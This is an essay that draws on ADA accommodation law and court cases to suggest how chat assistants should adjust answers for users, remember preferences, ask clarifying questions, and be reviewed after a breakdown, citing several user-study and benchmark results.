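The user with the lease now has a message for her brother and two rules for avoiding the penalty. She could still misread one of the rules, and next month she may come back with another document and not want to explain again how she needs to read it. Employers face the same problem after they agree to an accommodation. The EEOC describes their duty to accommodate as ongoing, because an employee may need one change for a while and a different one later. If an accommodation doesn't work and the employee still can't perform an essential function, the employer must look for an alternative. If there is none, it must try to move the employee to a vacant job she is qualified for, unless that would cause undue hardship.

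### Agreeing and then doing nothing

An employer can fail an employee by not acting on his request. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employee who uses a wheelchair asks his supervisor for an accessible parking space because the ordinary ones are too narrow for his van's ramp. The supervisor neither acts on the request nor passes it to someone who could. The employee asks again, but two months after his first request, nothing has happened. The EEOC treats this inaction as a denial that violates the ADA.

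The blind employee waited longer, three months for her equipment, but her employer had not broken the law. The EEOC judges a delay by its reason and length, how much the employer and employee each contributed to it, what the employer did in the meantime, and whether the accommodation was simple or complex. The blind employee's employer had acted as fast as it could and told her about the delay. The supervisor had no such explanation, and a parking space is fairly simple to provide.

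A chat assistant answers in seconds, but it can still fail as the supervisor did, by agreeing to a change and then not keeping it up. For example, a user asks for short lines and gets them twice before the long paragraphs return. By her third request, she has reason to think asking is pointless.

There is some evidence that models forget what a user prefers. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had five models talk to 50 simulated users over ten sessions each. The software that played the users also scored every reply from 1 to 5 on points such as length, formality and depth of explanation. All five models' scores fell between the third and sixth sessions. The conversations were designed to get harder at that point, which explains some of the fall, but Rahman and colleagues also found that the models lost track of users' preferences as conversations grew longer. When each model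 updated a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn, GPT-5's average rose from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91. The other three didn't improve. These models are old now and the gains were small, but keeping a short summary is an easy precaution.

Some adjustments, such as an audio version of a long report, take time. The assistant should then follow the example of the blind employee's employer. It can tell the user how long the recording will take and immediately give her the main figure in one line.

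### What people overlook after answering questions

Asking a user whether she is happy with the answer isn't enough to find out whether an adjustment works, because people can be happier with an assistant and also less likely to notice its mistakes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found this in *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 people who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a car, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner.

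Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to fit it themselves or have somebody do it. Half of the participants got the assistant's answer straight away. The other half were first asked two questions about their tastes, covering two of the three parts, and the assistant's answer followed their choices. For any part the assistant hadn't asked about, the software picked one of the two options at random.

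Each participant saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty answer about the lock might respect a participant's wish to fit it herself but give a delivery time of two weeks. For participants who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Participants could find every fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements.

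| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

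The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9), although they didn't report trusting it more.

Nearly all of the increase in accepted faulty answers came from answers with a fault in the part the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these answers and named the fault in 23% of them. When the fault was in the other part, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%. People who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty answers, which is close to the 43%.

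The questions made participants readier to accept any answer, but no worse at telling good answers from bad. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because the answers suited participants better. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of an answer that fits. The combined effect is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether its assistant should ask, since a real assistant also uses the replies.

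Whether the trade is a good one depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that one answer in ten is faulty (an invented rate), whether or not the assistant asks questions. At the acceptance rates in the table, the extra answers that people accept unchanged out of every hundred are:

correct: 90 × (0.76 − 0.61) = 13.5

faulty: 10 × (0.52 − 0.39) = 1.3

The questions are therefore worth asking as long as accepting a faulty answer is less than about ten times as bad as having to revise a good one. That is probably true of a restaurant booking, but it isn't true of a notice to a landlord, where a wrong date could waste hours and a revision takes a minute or two.

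The participants had nothing at stake, and people may check more carefully when their own money is involved. But the experiment also made checking unusually easy. The answers were only about 200 words long, while a real user may have mentioned her requirements twenty messages ago or never written them down. The faults were also relatively visible. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

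### Inviting a useful check

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show what they have checked and what they have assumed, and that asking users a question after the answer could prompt them to revisit their requirements. They also recommend that the software more thoroughly check the parts it has asked about, because users are likely to check those parts less. They didn't test any of this. They warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make it look as if nobody needs to check it.

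For the lease, suppose the assistant has asked whether the user would rather send her notice by ordinary mail or pay for a courier, and she chose ordinary mail. An answer telling her to mail it on 30 April would respect her choice and probably miss the deadline, because her landlord must receive the notice by 1 May. That is the smart lock mistake again. A better answer would be:

> Your notice has to arrive by 1 May. You chose ordinary mail, and I've allowed a week for delivery, so you'd need to mail it by 24 April. The lease gives your landlord's address as 12 Mill Road. Is that still right?

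The deadline is next to the mailing date, so she can compare them without searching the lease, and she can see that the week is an assumption. The closing question is about something only she may know. Asking "Does that look right?" would be easier, but it would invite the kind of reply Mack Taylor gave when his supervisor asked if he was all right.

The assistant should compare the dates itself before it sends the answer, since that takes none of her time. This matters most for the reader who finds errors hard to spot.

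A check on the form of the answer can be lighter. After the second condition, the assistant might ask, "Shall I carry on one at a time, or would you like the last three together?" If she wants to carry on, it shouldn't ask again. If she asks about something the assistant already explained under the first condition, the adjustment may not be working, even if she said it was.

### What to keep and what to leave out

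If the adjustment works, the user shouldn't have to negotiate it again next month. Similarly, the law doesn't require an employee to prove a permanent condition twice. In the example behind that rule, the employee has bipolar disorder, which his psychiatrist had said would always ease and then flare up again. The EEOC treats his condition as settled but his present need as open to discussion.

An assistant may also ask whether a need still exists. But it never needed proof of a condition, so it has no reason to keep a record of one. It can repeat the adjustment from a note that reads "short lines, one point at a time". Adding the word "concussion" would only create a risk that a model treats the user differently because of it, as several models have done with users who disclosed a disability.

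The ADA's confidentiality rule divides information in much the same way. An employer must keep medical information confidential, with a few exceptions. It may tell managers about an employee's necessary restrictions and accommodations, and first-aid staff about a disability that might require emergency treatment. It may not tell co-workers that she has an accommodation, because this usually reveals that she has a disability, but she is free to tell them herself. If co-workers ask why she gets special treatment, the EEOC suggests replying that the company helps anyone who has difficulties at work and respects their privacy.

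The rule for managers supports storing the adjustment without the diagnosis, since a manager can act on a restriction without knowing its cause. The rule for co-workers suggests that the adjustment can be revealing too. "Describe every image, I use a screen reader" reveals almost as much as a medical record. An operator therefore needs to protect stored adjustments too, and shouldn't pass them to advertisers or to its other services. A property company that runs a chat assistant for tenants and also screens rental applicants has an obvious temptation to share them between the two.

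Employers and assistants should differ in how long they keep the record. Employers must keep requests for accommodation on file for at least a year, and until any dispute ends, because investigators may need them. A user of an assistant rarely needs such a file. She should be able to see what the assistant has stored about her, correct it, and delete it whenever she likes.

Even an accurate note about a user's needs can do harm if the assistant applies it in the wrong situation. Short lines are for text the user reads herself. If she asks for a formal letter to her landlord, cutting it to three lines might leave out something the lease requires. If her brother borrows her account to ask about his mortgage, he doesn't need her adjustments and may not know that she has any.

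### When memory makes answers worse

Stored information about users helps less than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions they had actually asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to details from the person's history and the other without. After the researchers excluded unreliable responses, 821 judgments remained.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
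|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage, and people liked the answers least when the model used it most readily. With the middle instruction, people preferred answers that used memory from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't describe an average question. The figures also cover many kinds of personal details, and users may well welcome a format change they requested more than a reminder of their hobbies.

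When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side only 68% of the time, and 59% of the time if their first preference had been slight. An assistant therefore shouldn't turn one mild choice into a permanent setting. In pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. Two automated judges, of the kind many developers use to test their models, chose it in 67% and 81% of the same pairs. A developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that users wanted more personalization when they wanted less.

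Models also bring up memories where they don't belong, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that this is widespread. In one of its examples, a remembered preference leads a model to recommend fast tracks that clearly conflict with what the user needs now. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of restraint with 200 synthetic users built from pooled records of real social media activity. For instance, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user once looked into facial surgery.

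On questions where the model had to leave out a sensitive event in the user's life, scores ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 77.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When users had asked for something to be left out, or mentioning personal details would have been awkward, scores ranged from 59.7% to 83.4%, so even the best system failed about one time in six. The questions were designed to be hard and another model graded the answers, so the scores don't show how often models make these mistakes in ordinary use.

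The way a system stores memories can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 kept up with changed preferences 79.7% of the time with a written summary and 56.9% with a database that retrieved individual memories. Gemini 3.5 Flash was much better at leaving out sensitive events when it had a condensed written summary instead of the user's entire history (60.2%), but the change made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. An operator therefore can't assume that a way of storing memories that works well with one model will work with another.

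Jiang and colleagues also count it as a failure if a response states the user's preference outright, as in "I know you like X". The advice to tell users when something has been simplified seems to conflict with this, but in that case the user asked for the adjustment. "I've kept this to short lines, as you asked last time" reminds her of her request and shows her what she can change. Once per conversation is enough, since it would become tiresome in every message.

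### Remembering how much to ask

A user's attitude to clarifying questions is also worth remembering. Rahman and colleagues gave their simulated users six such attitudes. Some users dislike questions and accept at most one, and only when the stakes are high. Some want a single precise question before the answer, and others enjoy two or three in quick succession. The rest prefer a stated assumption, a best guess followed by one question, or all the questions in one numbered list.

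A language model proposed these types and the researchers edited them, so the list is plausible, but there is no evidence of how common each type is among real people. *Is That Clear?* provides a little of that evidence. Most of its participants didn't mind answering two multiple-choice questions, but 17% agreed that it took extra effort. An assistant can't satisfy all of them with one policy, and it would be absurd to begin every conversation by asking how many questions the user would like. It can wait until the user comments on the questions or ignores two in a row, and then ask fewer.

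The table shows what an assistant might keep from the conversations about the lease.

| What the user said | What to store | Where it applies | When to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls of text haven't worked since her concussion | Short lines, one point at a time | Anything she will read herself | When she asks for more detail, or after a few months |
| She is on her phone between two meetings | Nothing | This conversation | Never |
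| She wants one sentence to text to her brother | Nothing | That message | Never |
| "Stop asking me things" | State assumptions; ask only before acts that can't be undone | All conversations | When a wrong assumption has cost her time |

The first row needs a date because people recover. The EEOC gives the example of an employee who needs two days off a week, but only during six weeks of chemotherapy. If the user returns in the autumn with a new lease, the assistant can use short lines without asking and mention that the full version is available. If she says she can manage long text again, it should give her the full version and delete the note.

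## Judging good faith and who caused a breakdown

Some dialogues about an accommodation break down, ending without a working solution. The employee usually says nobody listened, and the employer says she never explained what she needed. Neither the ADA nor its regulations assign responsibility for a breakdown, so judges have had to infer it from letters, memos and testimony. Someone reviewing why an assistant failed a user has a similar record in the transcript.

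### The test in *Beck*

Other courts have borrowed the test from the Seventh Circuit's *Beck v. University of Wisconsin Board of Regents* (1996). Lorraine Beck, a university secretary, had osteoarthritis and depression. In June 1992 she returned from the hospital with a doctor's letter which said that her depression might require "some reasonable accommodation" but didn't name one. The university asked her to sign a release so it could get more information from the doctor. She never signed it, and a planned meeting about accommodations never took place.

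In August a second letter suggested an adjustable keyboard, help with her workload, and work matched to what she and the staff thought she could manage. The university replied that it still didn't understand what she needed. It gave her a wrist rest, one supervisor, one task at a time and a different office, which she found cold and isolated. When she complained of having too little to do, her supervisor put her on the switchboard.

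The judges refused to set a fixed rule, because neither side should be able to cause a breakdown in order to escape liability or impose it on the other. Instead, courts should try to "isolate the cause of the breakdown and then assign responsibility". A party that obstructs or delays the process isn't acting in good faith, and the same may be true of one that fails to communicate. If the cause is missing information that only one party could have supplied, that party may be at fault for withholding it. Beck lost because the missing information was about her health, and the university had asked for it more than once and had acted on what it knew.

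The test is sensible, but its application to Beck is debatable. The second letter did mention a keyboard, and nobody could follow its advice about her workload without talking to her. The university sent a memo, but in a meeting it might have learned things that a doctor couldn't tell it, such as which of her tasks wore her out.

The Third Circuit adopted the test in Katherine Taylor's case and listed steps by which an employer can show good faith:

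- meet the employee who has asked for an accommodation
- ask about her condition and the limitations it causes
- ask what she specifically wants
- show some sign of having considered her request
- offer and discuss alternatives if the request is too burdensome

The court gave these as examples, so an employer that skips one hasn't necessarily acted in bad faith. It also said the employer isn't to blame if, after the two have talked, the employee withholds information the employer needs or ignores its request for a more detailed proposal.

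### Two employers that didn't discuss the request

Robert Bultemeyer, the custodian whose psychiatrist asked for a less stressful school, had paranoid schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. At an earlier school, his employer had excused him from cleaning classrooms. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Bultemeyer v. Fort Wayne Community Schools* (1996), he was due back from a long disability leave in May 1994 when Brenda Singleton, who handled employee relations, assigned him to one of the district's largest schools and told him to expect no special accommodations there. He toured the building with the foreman, who remarked that at his walking pace he would never finish on time.

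Bultemeyer told Singleton that he couldn't work at that school but wasn't resigning. He didn't report for work, and he skipped a required medical exam because he was afraid he would pass it and have to start. Singleton dismissed him. A few hours later he delivered the psychiatrist's letter, and she didn't reply.

The judges noticed that nobody had asked the employee what he found stressful, though he appeared to have failed at every step. It might have been the foreman, and a conversation could have solved that. The district argued that the school was no more stressful than its other schools, but the judges answered that the district couldn't measure what was stressful to him. They didn't think a letter arriving a few hours late justified ending the dialogue, and they sent the case back for trial.

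The process broke down more slowly in *Barnett*, a Ninth Circuit case. Robert Barnett hurt his back handling cargo for U.S. Air and moved to the mail room. In August 1992 he learned that two colleagues with more seniority planned to transfer there, which would have forced him back to cargo. He asked to stay in the mail room as an accommodation. The airline left him there for nearly five months without answering, then put him on leave without any real discussion of his request. He suggested lifting equipment, or a cargo job with only desk work. The airline rejected both by letter and told him that he could bid for other jobs, which he already had the right to do. The only equipment it offered was a forklift, which the judges considered excessive for lifting a suitcase.

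Barnett kept his job in the mail room during those five months, so the wait alone did him little harm. But the airline apparently didn't use the time to find out which lifting devices would work.

### An employee who walked out

The First Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kohl's Department Stores, Inc* (2014) is the hardest of these cases, and the judges split two to one. Pamela Manning, a full-time sales associate with type 1 diabetes, worked regular daytime hours until Kohl's reorganized its staffing and gave her unpredictable hours. These included "swing shifts", a late shift followed by an early one the next morning. Her doctor wrote that this schedule made it difficult to match her insulin to her work, and asked for a predictable day shift.

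The store manager, Tricia Carr, consulted human resources, which told her that Manning would still have to work nights but that the store could excuse her from the swing shifts. At their meeting on 31 March 2010, Carr told Manning that she couldn't have a steady nine-to-five schedule, but didn't mention the swing shifts. Manning said she had no choice but to quit, put down her keys and left the room. Carr followed her and asked her to reconsider and discuss other accommodations. Manning replied, "Well, you just told me Corporate wouldn't do anything for me." Carr phoned ten days later with the same request. Manning asked what her schedule would be, Carr said she would have to check with the corporate office, and they didn't speak again.

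The majority held Manning primarily responsible for the breakdown because she had ignored two invitations to keep talking. They added that she might well have had a case if the matter had ended with the refusal. They also limited their ruling to the "highly idiosyncratic facts", which included signs that someone at the EEOC had told her to stop talking to Kohl's.

Judge Kayatta, dissenting, would have let a jury decide. Kohl's had already found an accommodation it could make, but Carr never offered it during two conversations in the store and one by phone. In Kayatta's view, the ruling meant that an employer need only "keep its lips moving" until the employee lost heart. He also cited an earlier decision to show that the last act in the process isn't always what caused the breakdown.

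The dissent applies the test more convincingly. Only Kohl's knew that it could drop the swing shifts, so under *Beck* it was withholding information that only it could provide. Manning might have turned the offer down, since she also wanted to avoid nights, but nobody can know because she never heard it. The full court declined to rehear the case in February 2015, according to *First Circuit Reiterates Importance of Good Faith in ADA Interactive Process* (National Law Review, 2015).

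### When no accommodation was possible

Courts disagree about whether an employer who ignores an employee's request has done something wrong if it later turns out that nothing could have helped her do her job.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *Willis v. Conopco, Inc.* (1997), Lynda Willis argued that she shouldn't have to produce evidence that a reasonable accommodation existed. The court ruled that she had to, and remarked that the ADA is "not intended to punish employers for behaving callously" if no accommodation was possible. A later Eleventh Circuit opinion also puts the burden of identifying an accommodation on the employee. This makes some sense, because the ADA requires accommodations, and a conversation is only a means of finding one.

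The Third Circuit quoted the same remark and agreed with it up to a point, but objected that an employer that never talks to the employee keeps evidence of what was possible from coming out. The court therefore held that when an employee has evidence of bad faith, judges should be reluctant to dismiss her claim without a trial. The jury may also consider that an honest search might have found accommodations nobody has mentioned.

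The Ninth Circuit took much the same position in *Barnett*. An employer that fails to engage in good faith is liable if a reasonable accommodation would have been possible, and a court can order the employer to take part. In 2002 the Supreme Court vacated that judgment over its treatment of seniority rules and did not decide the question about failed dialogues. The First Circuit doesn't treat the interactive process as an absolute requirement and decides case by case.

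California's Fair Employment and Housing Act goes further, making it unlawful in itself for an employer to fail to engage in a timely, good-faith interactive process after a request. New York City's Human Rights Law has a similar rule for what it calls a "cooperative dialogue", and the employer must give its final decision in writing. AELE's *Law Library of Case Summaries* describes a deputy district attorney who sued a California county both for failing to accommodate him and for failing to engage in the process. The two claims overlap, however, because a California appeals court held in *Scotch v. Art Institute of California* (2009) that an employee suing over the process must still identify an accommodation that would have been available at the time.

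For an assistant, the stricter approach makes more sense. A reviewer isn't awarding damages, so it is fair to record a failed dialogue as a fault even if it made no difference to the result. Suppose a user asks twice for an audio version in a product that has none, and the assistant ignores both requests. She couldn't have had the audio, but a plain "I can't do that here" would have let her look elsewhere. An assistant that ignores requests it can't meet will probably also ignore some it could have met.

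A reviewer can also rerun the same conversation with a different reply to recover some of the evidence that is lost when an employer stays silent. The rerun may show that a short, accurate answer was available, but it won't show how the real user would have responded.

### Reading the transcript

A reviewer assessing an assistant's good faith should judge what it did, given what it knew at the time, and investigate the cause separately. Judges sometimes guess at motives when they assess good faith. In Bultemeyer's case, they suspected that the district had grown tired of accommodating him. Guessing at an assistant's motives isn't worthwhile. It may send the same long answer twice because it misread the user, because its training favored long answers, or because the operator required them, and the text could be identical in each case.

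The table adapts the courts' tests and the Third Circuit's list of steps for this purpose.

| Point | What to look for | What counts against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The first sign that an answer wasn't working | The sign was plain, and the next answer took no account of it |
| Response | A change, a useful question or a stated limit | It sent the same answer again, or agreed to a change and didn't make it |
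| Relevance of questions | Whether each reply could have changed what it did next | It asked for a diagnosis, or for something the user had already said |
| Alternatives | Another option when it couldn't do what she asked | It refused and stopped, or kept back an option it had |
| Result | Whether she could find and use what she needed | The form suited her but a fact she needed was missing or wrong |
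| Follow-up | A check on the point most likely to fail | It never checked, or dropped the adjustment later |

Not every row applies to every conversation. If the first answer suited the user, the assistant had no reason to ask anything, and the reviewer shouldn't mark it down for not doing so. To judge the result, the reviewer has to compare the answer with the lease or other source it was based on. A user's "thanks, perfect" is weak evidence that the answer was right, particularly because people who have answered an assistant's questions tend to check its answers less.

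The reviewer also needs the operator's instructions and a record of what the software showed the model. Without them, the reviewer can't tell an assistant that was obeying a hidden rule from one that was ignoring the user. Even with a full record, reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the judges in *Kohl's* did over mostly undisputed facts, so it is worth having two people read the difficult cases separately.

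### Why counting questions misleads

An operator can count clarifying questions faster than they can read transcripts, but the count is a poor measure of how well an assistant decides when to ask. Suppose that 40 of 100 requests are unclear enough to need a question and 60 are not. The assistant decides correctly if it asks about an unclear request or goes ahead with a clear one. The table compares four invented assistants.

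| Assistant | Questions asked | Unclear requests it asked about (of 40) | Clear requests it went ahead with (of 60) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always asks | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Asks selectively | 38 | 32 | 54 | 86 |
| Asks in the wrong places | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The assistant that always asks catches every unclear request but decides correctly in only 40 cases, fewer than the assistant that never asks. The last assistant asks 40 questions, the same as the number of unclear requests, but 30 of them go to people who were already clear. The selective assistant asks two fewer questions than the last one and makes more than twice as many correct decisions.

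The number of correct decisions is a better measure, and the experiments with CLEAT reported something similar alongside the score on the task itself. But it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the lease example, a question took a minute of the user's time, and guessing the date silently wasted 1.7 minutes more, on average, than asking. If all the requests were like that, the assistant that always asks would waste 60 minutes on needless questions. The selective one would waste:

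8 × 1.7 + 6 × 1 = 19.6 minutes

If the unclear requests were like the notice to the landlord, each silent guess would waste 21.5 minutes more than a question, and the selective assistant would do worse than the one that always asks:

8 × 21.5 + 6 × 1 = 178 minutes

An operator should therefore score ordinary answers separately from acts that can't be undone. An assistant that makes 86 correct decisions out of 100 may be excellent at explaining leases but unfit to send letters about them. Neither score shows whether the assistant asked good questions. If a user's request was unclear, asking for the date of her concussion would count as a correct decision even if the unclear part was something else.

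### A failed conversation about the lease

Suppose the user in version A goes to a tenants' advice site. She pastes in her lease, says that long blocks of text haven't worked for her since a concussion, and asks what it would cost to leave on 30 June. The operator has instructed the assistant to quote in full every clause it relies on, but users can't see this instruction.

The assistant replies with 900 words, putting the $2,400 fee in the sixth paragraph and the penalty clause, which could add $3,000, in the last. The user writes "too much, I got lost". The assistant asks when she had the concussion and whether she has trouble concentrating. She answers "just make it shorter please", and the assistant sends 700 words in the same order. She doesn't write again. On 28 April she emails her landlord notice, which triggers the penalty.

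The user gave notice in her first message, including the limitation, and repeated it twice. The assistant's one attempt at a dialogue was to ask about her health, which couldn't have helped it shorten anything. It offered no alternative and never told her that it had to quote the clauses. It also had more room than it used, because the operator's instruction said nothing about order. It could have put two lines above the quotations:

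> Leaving on 30 June costs $2,400. You can avoid a $3,000 penalty by paying any rent you owe before you leave and sending your notice by post, not email, so that it arrives by 1 May.

The operator is at fault too. It probably wanted to stop the assistant from misquoting leases, which is a good reason, but it made every answer long for every user. It could have let the assistant summarize a clause and offer the full text on request.

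To see how much each contributed, the reviewer can change one thing at a time and rerun the conversation several times for each change, because a model's answers vary. If the answers become short when the reviewer removes the instruction, the instruction was an important cause. If they stay long, the operator has a problem with the assistant that a new instruction may not fix. The reviewer can also keep the instruction, put the two lines at the top, and check whether the answer still complies. Fixing either the instruction or the order of the answer might have saved her $3,000. The operator can fix both and, unlike a court deciding who pays, doesn't need to settle which was the real cause.

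The user could have read to the last paragraph before she sent the email, as an employer's lawyer would certainly point out, but she had reported having exactly this trouble with long text.

### When a user goes quiet

Like Manning, the user stopped replying, but there are several reasons to hold this against the user less than the First Circuit held it against Manning.

A user's silence is harder to interpret. When Manning cleared out her locker, Carr knew the problem was unsolved and could phone her. A user who stops writing may have found her answer, and most chat assistants can't contact her to ask.

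The user doesn't know that she is taking part in a process. Nobody has told her that her next message matters, and she has no duty to cooperate with the assistant. By contrast, the law expects an employee to cooperate and requires her employer to post notices about the ADA. An employee also has a strong reason to keep talking because she could lose wages, whereas a user may reasonably decide that a third attempt isn't worth her time.

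A user may also go quiet because of the difficulty she needs help with. Bultemeyer stayed away from work and from his medical exam, and the judges attributed this to his illness rather than stubbornness. A user who finds reading exhausting has a similar reason to stop after 1,600 words. If reviewers blamed such users for leaving, they would give the assistant its highest marks for conversations in which it had worn the user out.

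A reviewer should still consider the user's silence when judging who caused a breakdown. Suppose the assistant had given her the fee for June in one line, explained that the fee was different in other months, and asked which month she was leaving. If she never answered, the assistant did nothing wrong, because only she knew the month, the question was short and relevant, and she already had useful information. That resembles the court's account of *Beck*. The reviewer shouldn't mark the conversation as a failure just because it ended early.

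### The model or the software around it

An assistant consists of a model and the software that runs it, so blaming "the assistant" for a breakdown may not be specific enough. This software, often called a harness, assembles the model's input and manages its use of tools. If the harness cuts the user's first message out of a long conversation, the model can't take into account what she wrote there.

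In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the goal, context and constraints in a request each affect whether an agent asks questions. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory, and wrote seven versions of each, one with complete instructions and six in which one of these parts was ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with every pairing of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do with a reply.

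When instructions were incomplete, how often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Almost all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, the standard deviation was 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models. The experiment therefore shows that the harness can matter more than the model, but four harnesses are too few to show that it usually does.

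Agents in NullClaw also asked about 6 points more often when the instructions were complete, so some of the extra questions were needless. Whether extra questions are likely to help also depends on the pairing of model and harness. Huang and colleagues estimated the possible benefit by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with complete instructions. By this estimate, asking would have raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 27.2 points in NullClaw and 0.4 in OpenClaw, another harness. Part of this difference is unrelated to asking, because with complete instructions the model succeeded in 76.4% of runs in NullClaw and only 35.4% in OpenClaw. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated benefit was slightly larger in OpenClaw.

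An unfinished task doesn't show that an agent stopped to ask, either. Huang and colleagues looked closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness on tasks with a missing goal. In 112 runs, the agent broke no rules but didn't finish. It asked for clarification in 55 of them and asked nothing in the other 57. A reviewer who saw only the results couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The results for constraints help separate the operator's fault from the assistant's. When Huang and colleagues left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but none of those runs complied with all the rules. Agents asked for clarification in only 4.9% of runs. It would be harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, and as in *Beck*, the fault lies mainly with the party that had the information, which in a deployed assistant is often the operator. When the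 rule was present but ambiguous, agents complied in 46.6% of runs and asked in 5.8%. They had some warning, so they deserve more blame than when the rule was missing, although whoever wrote the ambiguous rule shares it.

An operator whose assistant rarely asks useful questions should therefore try the same model in different software, and a different model in the same software, before deciding which to replace.
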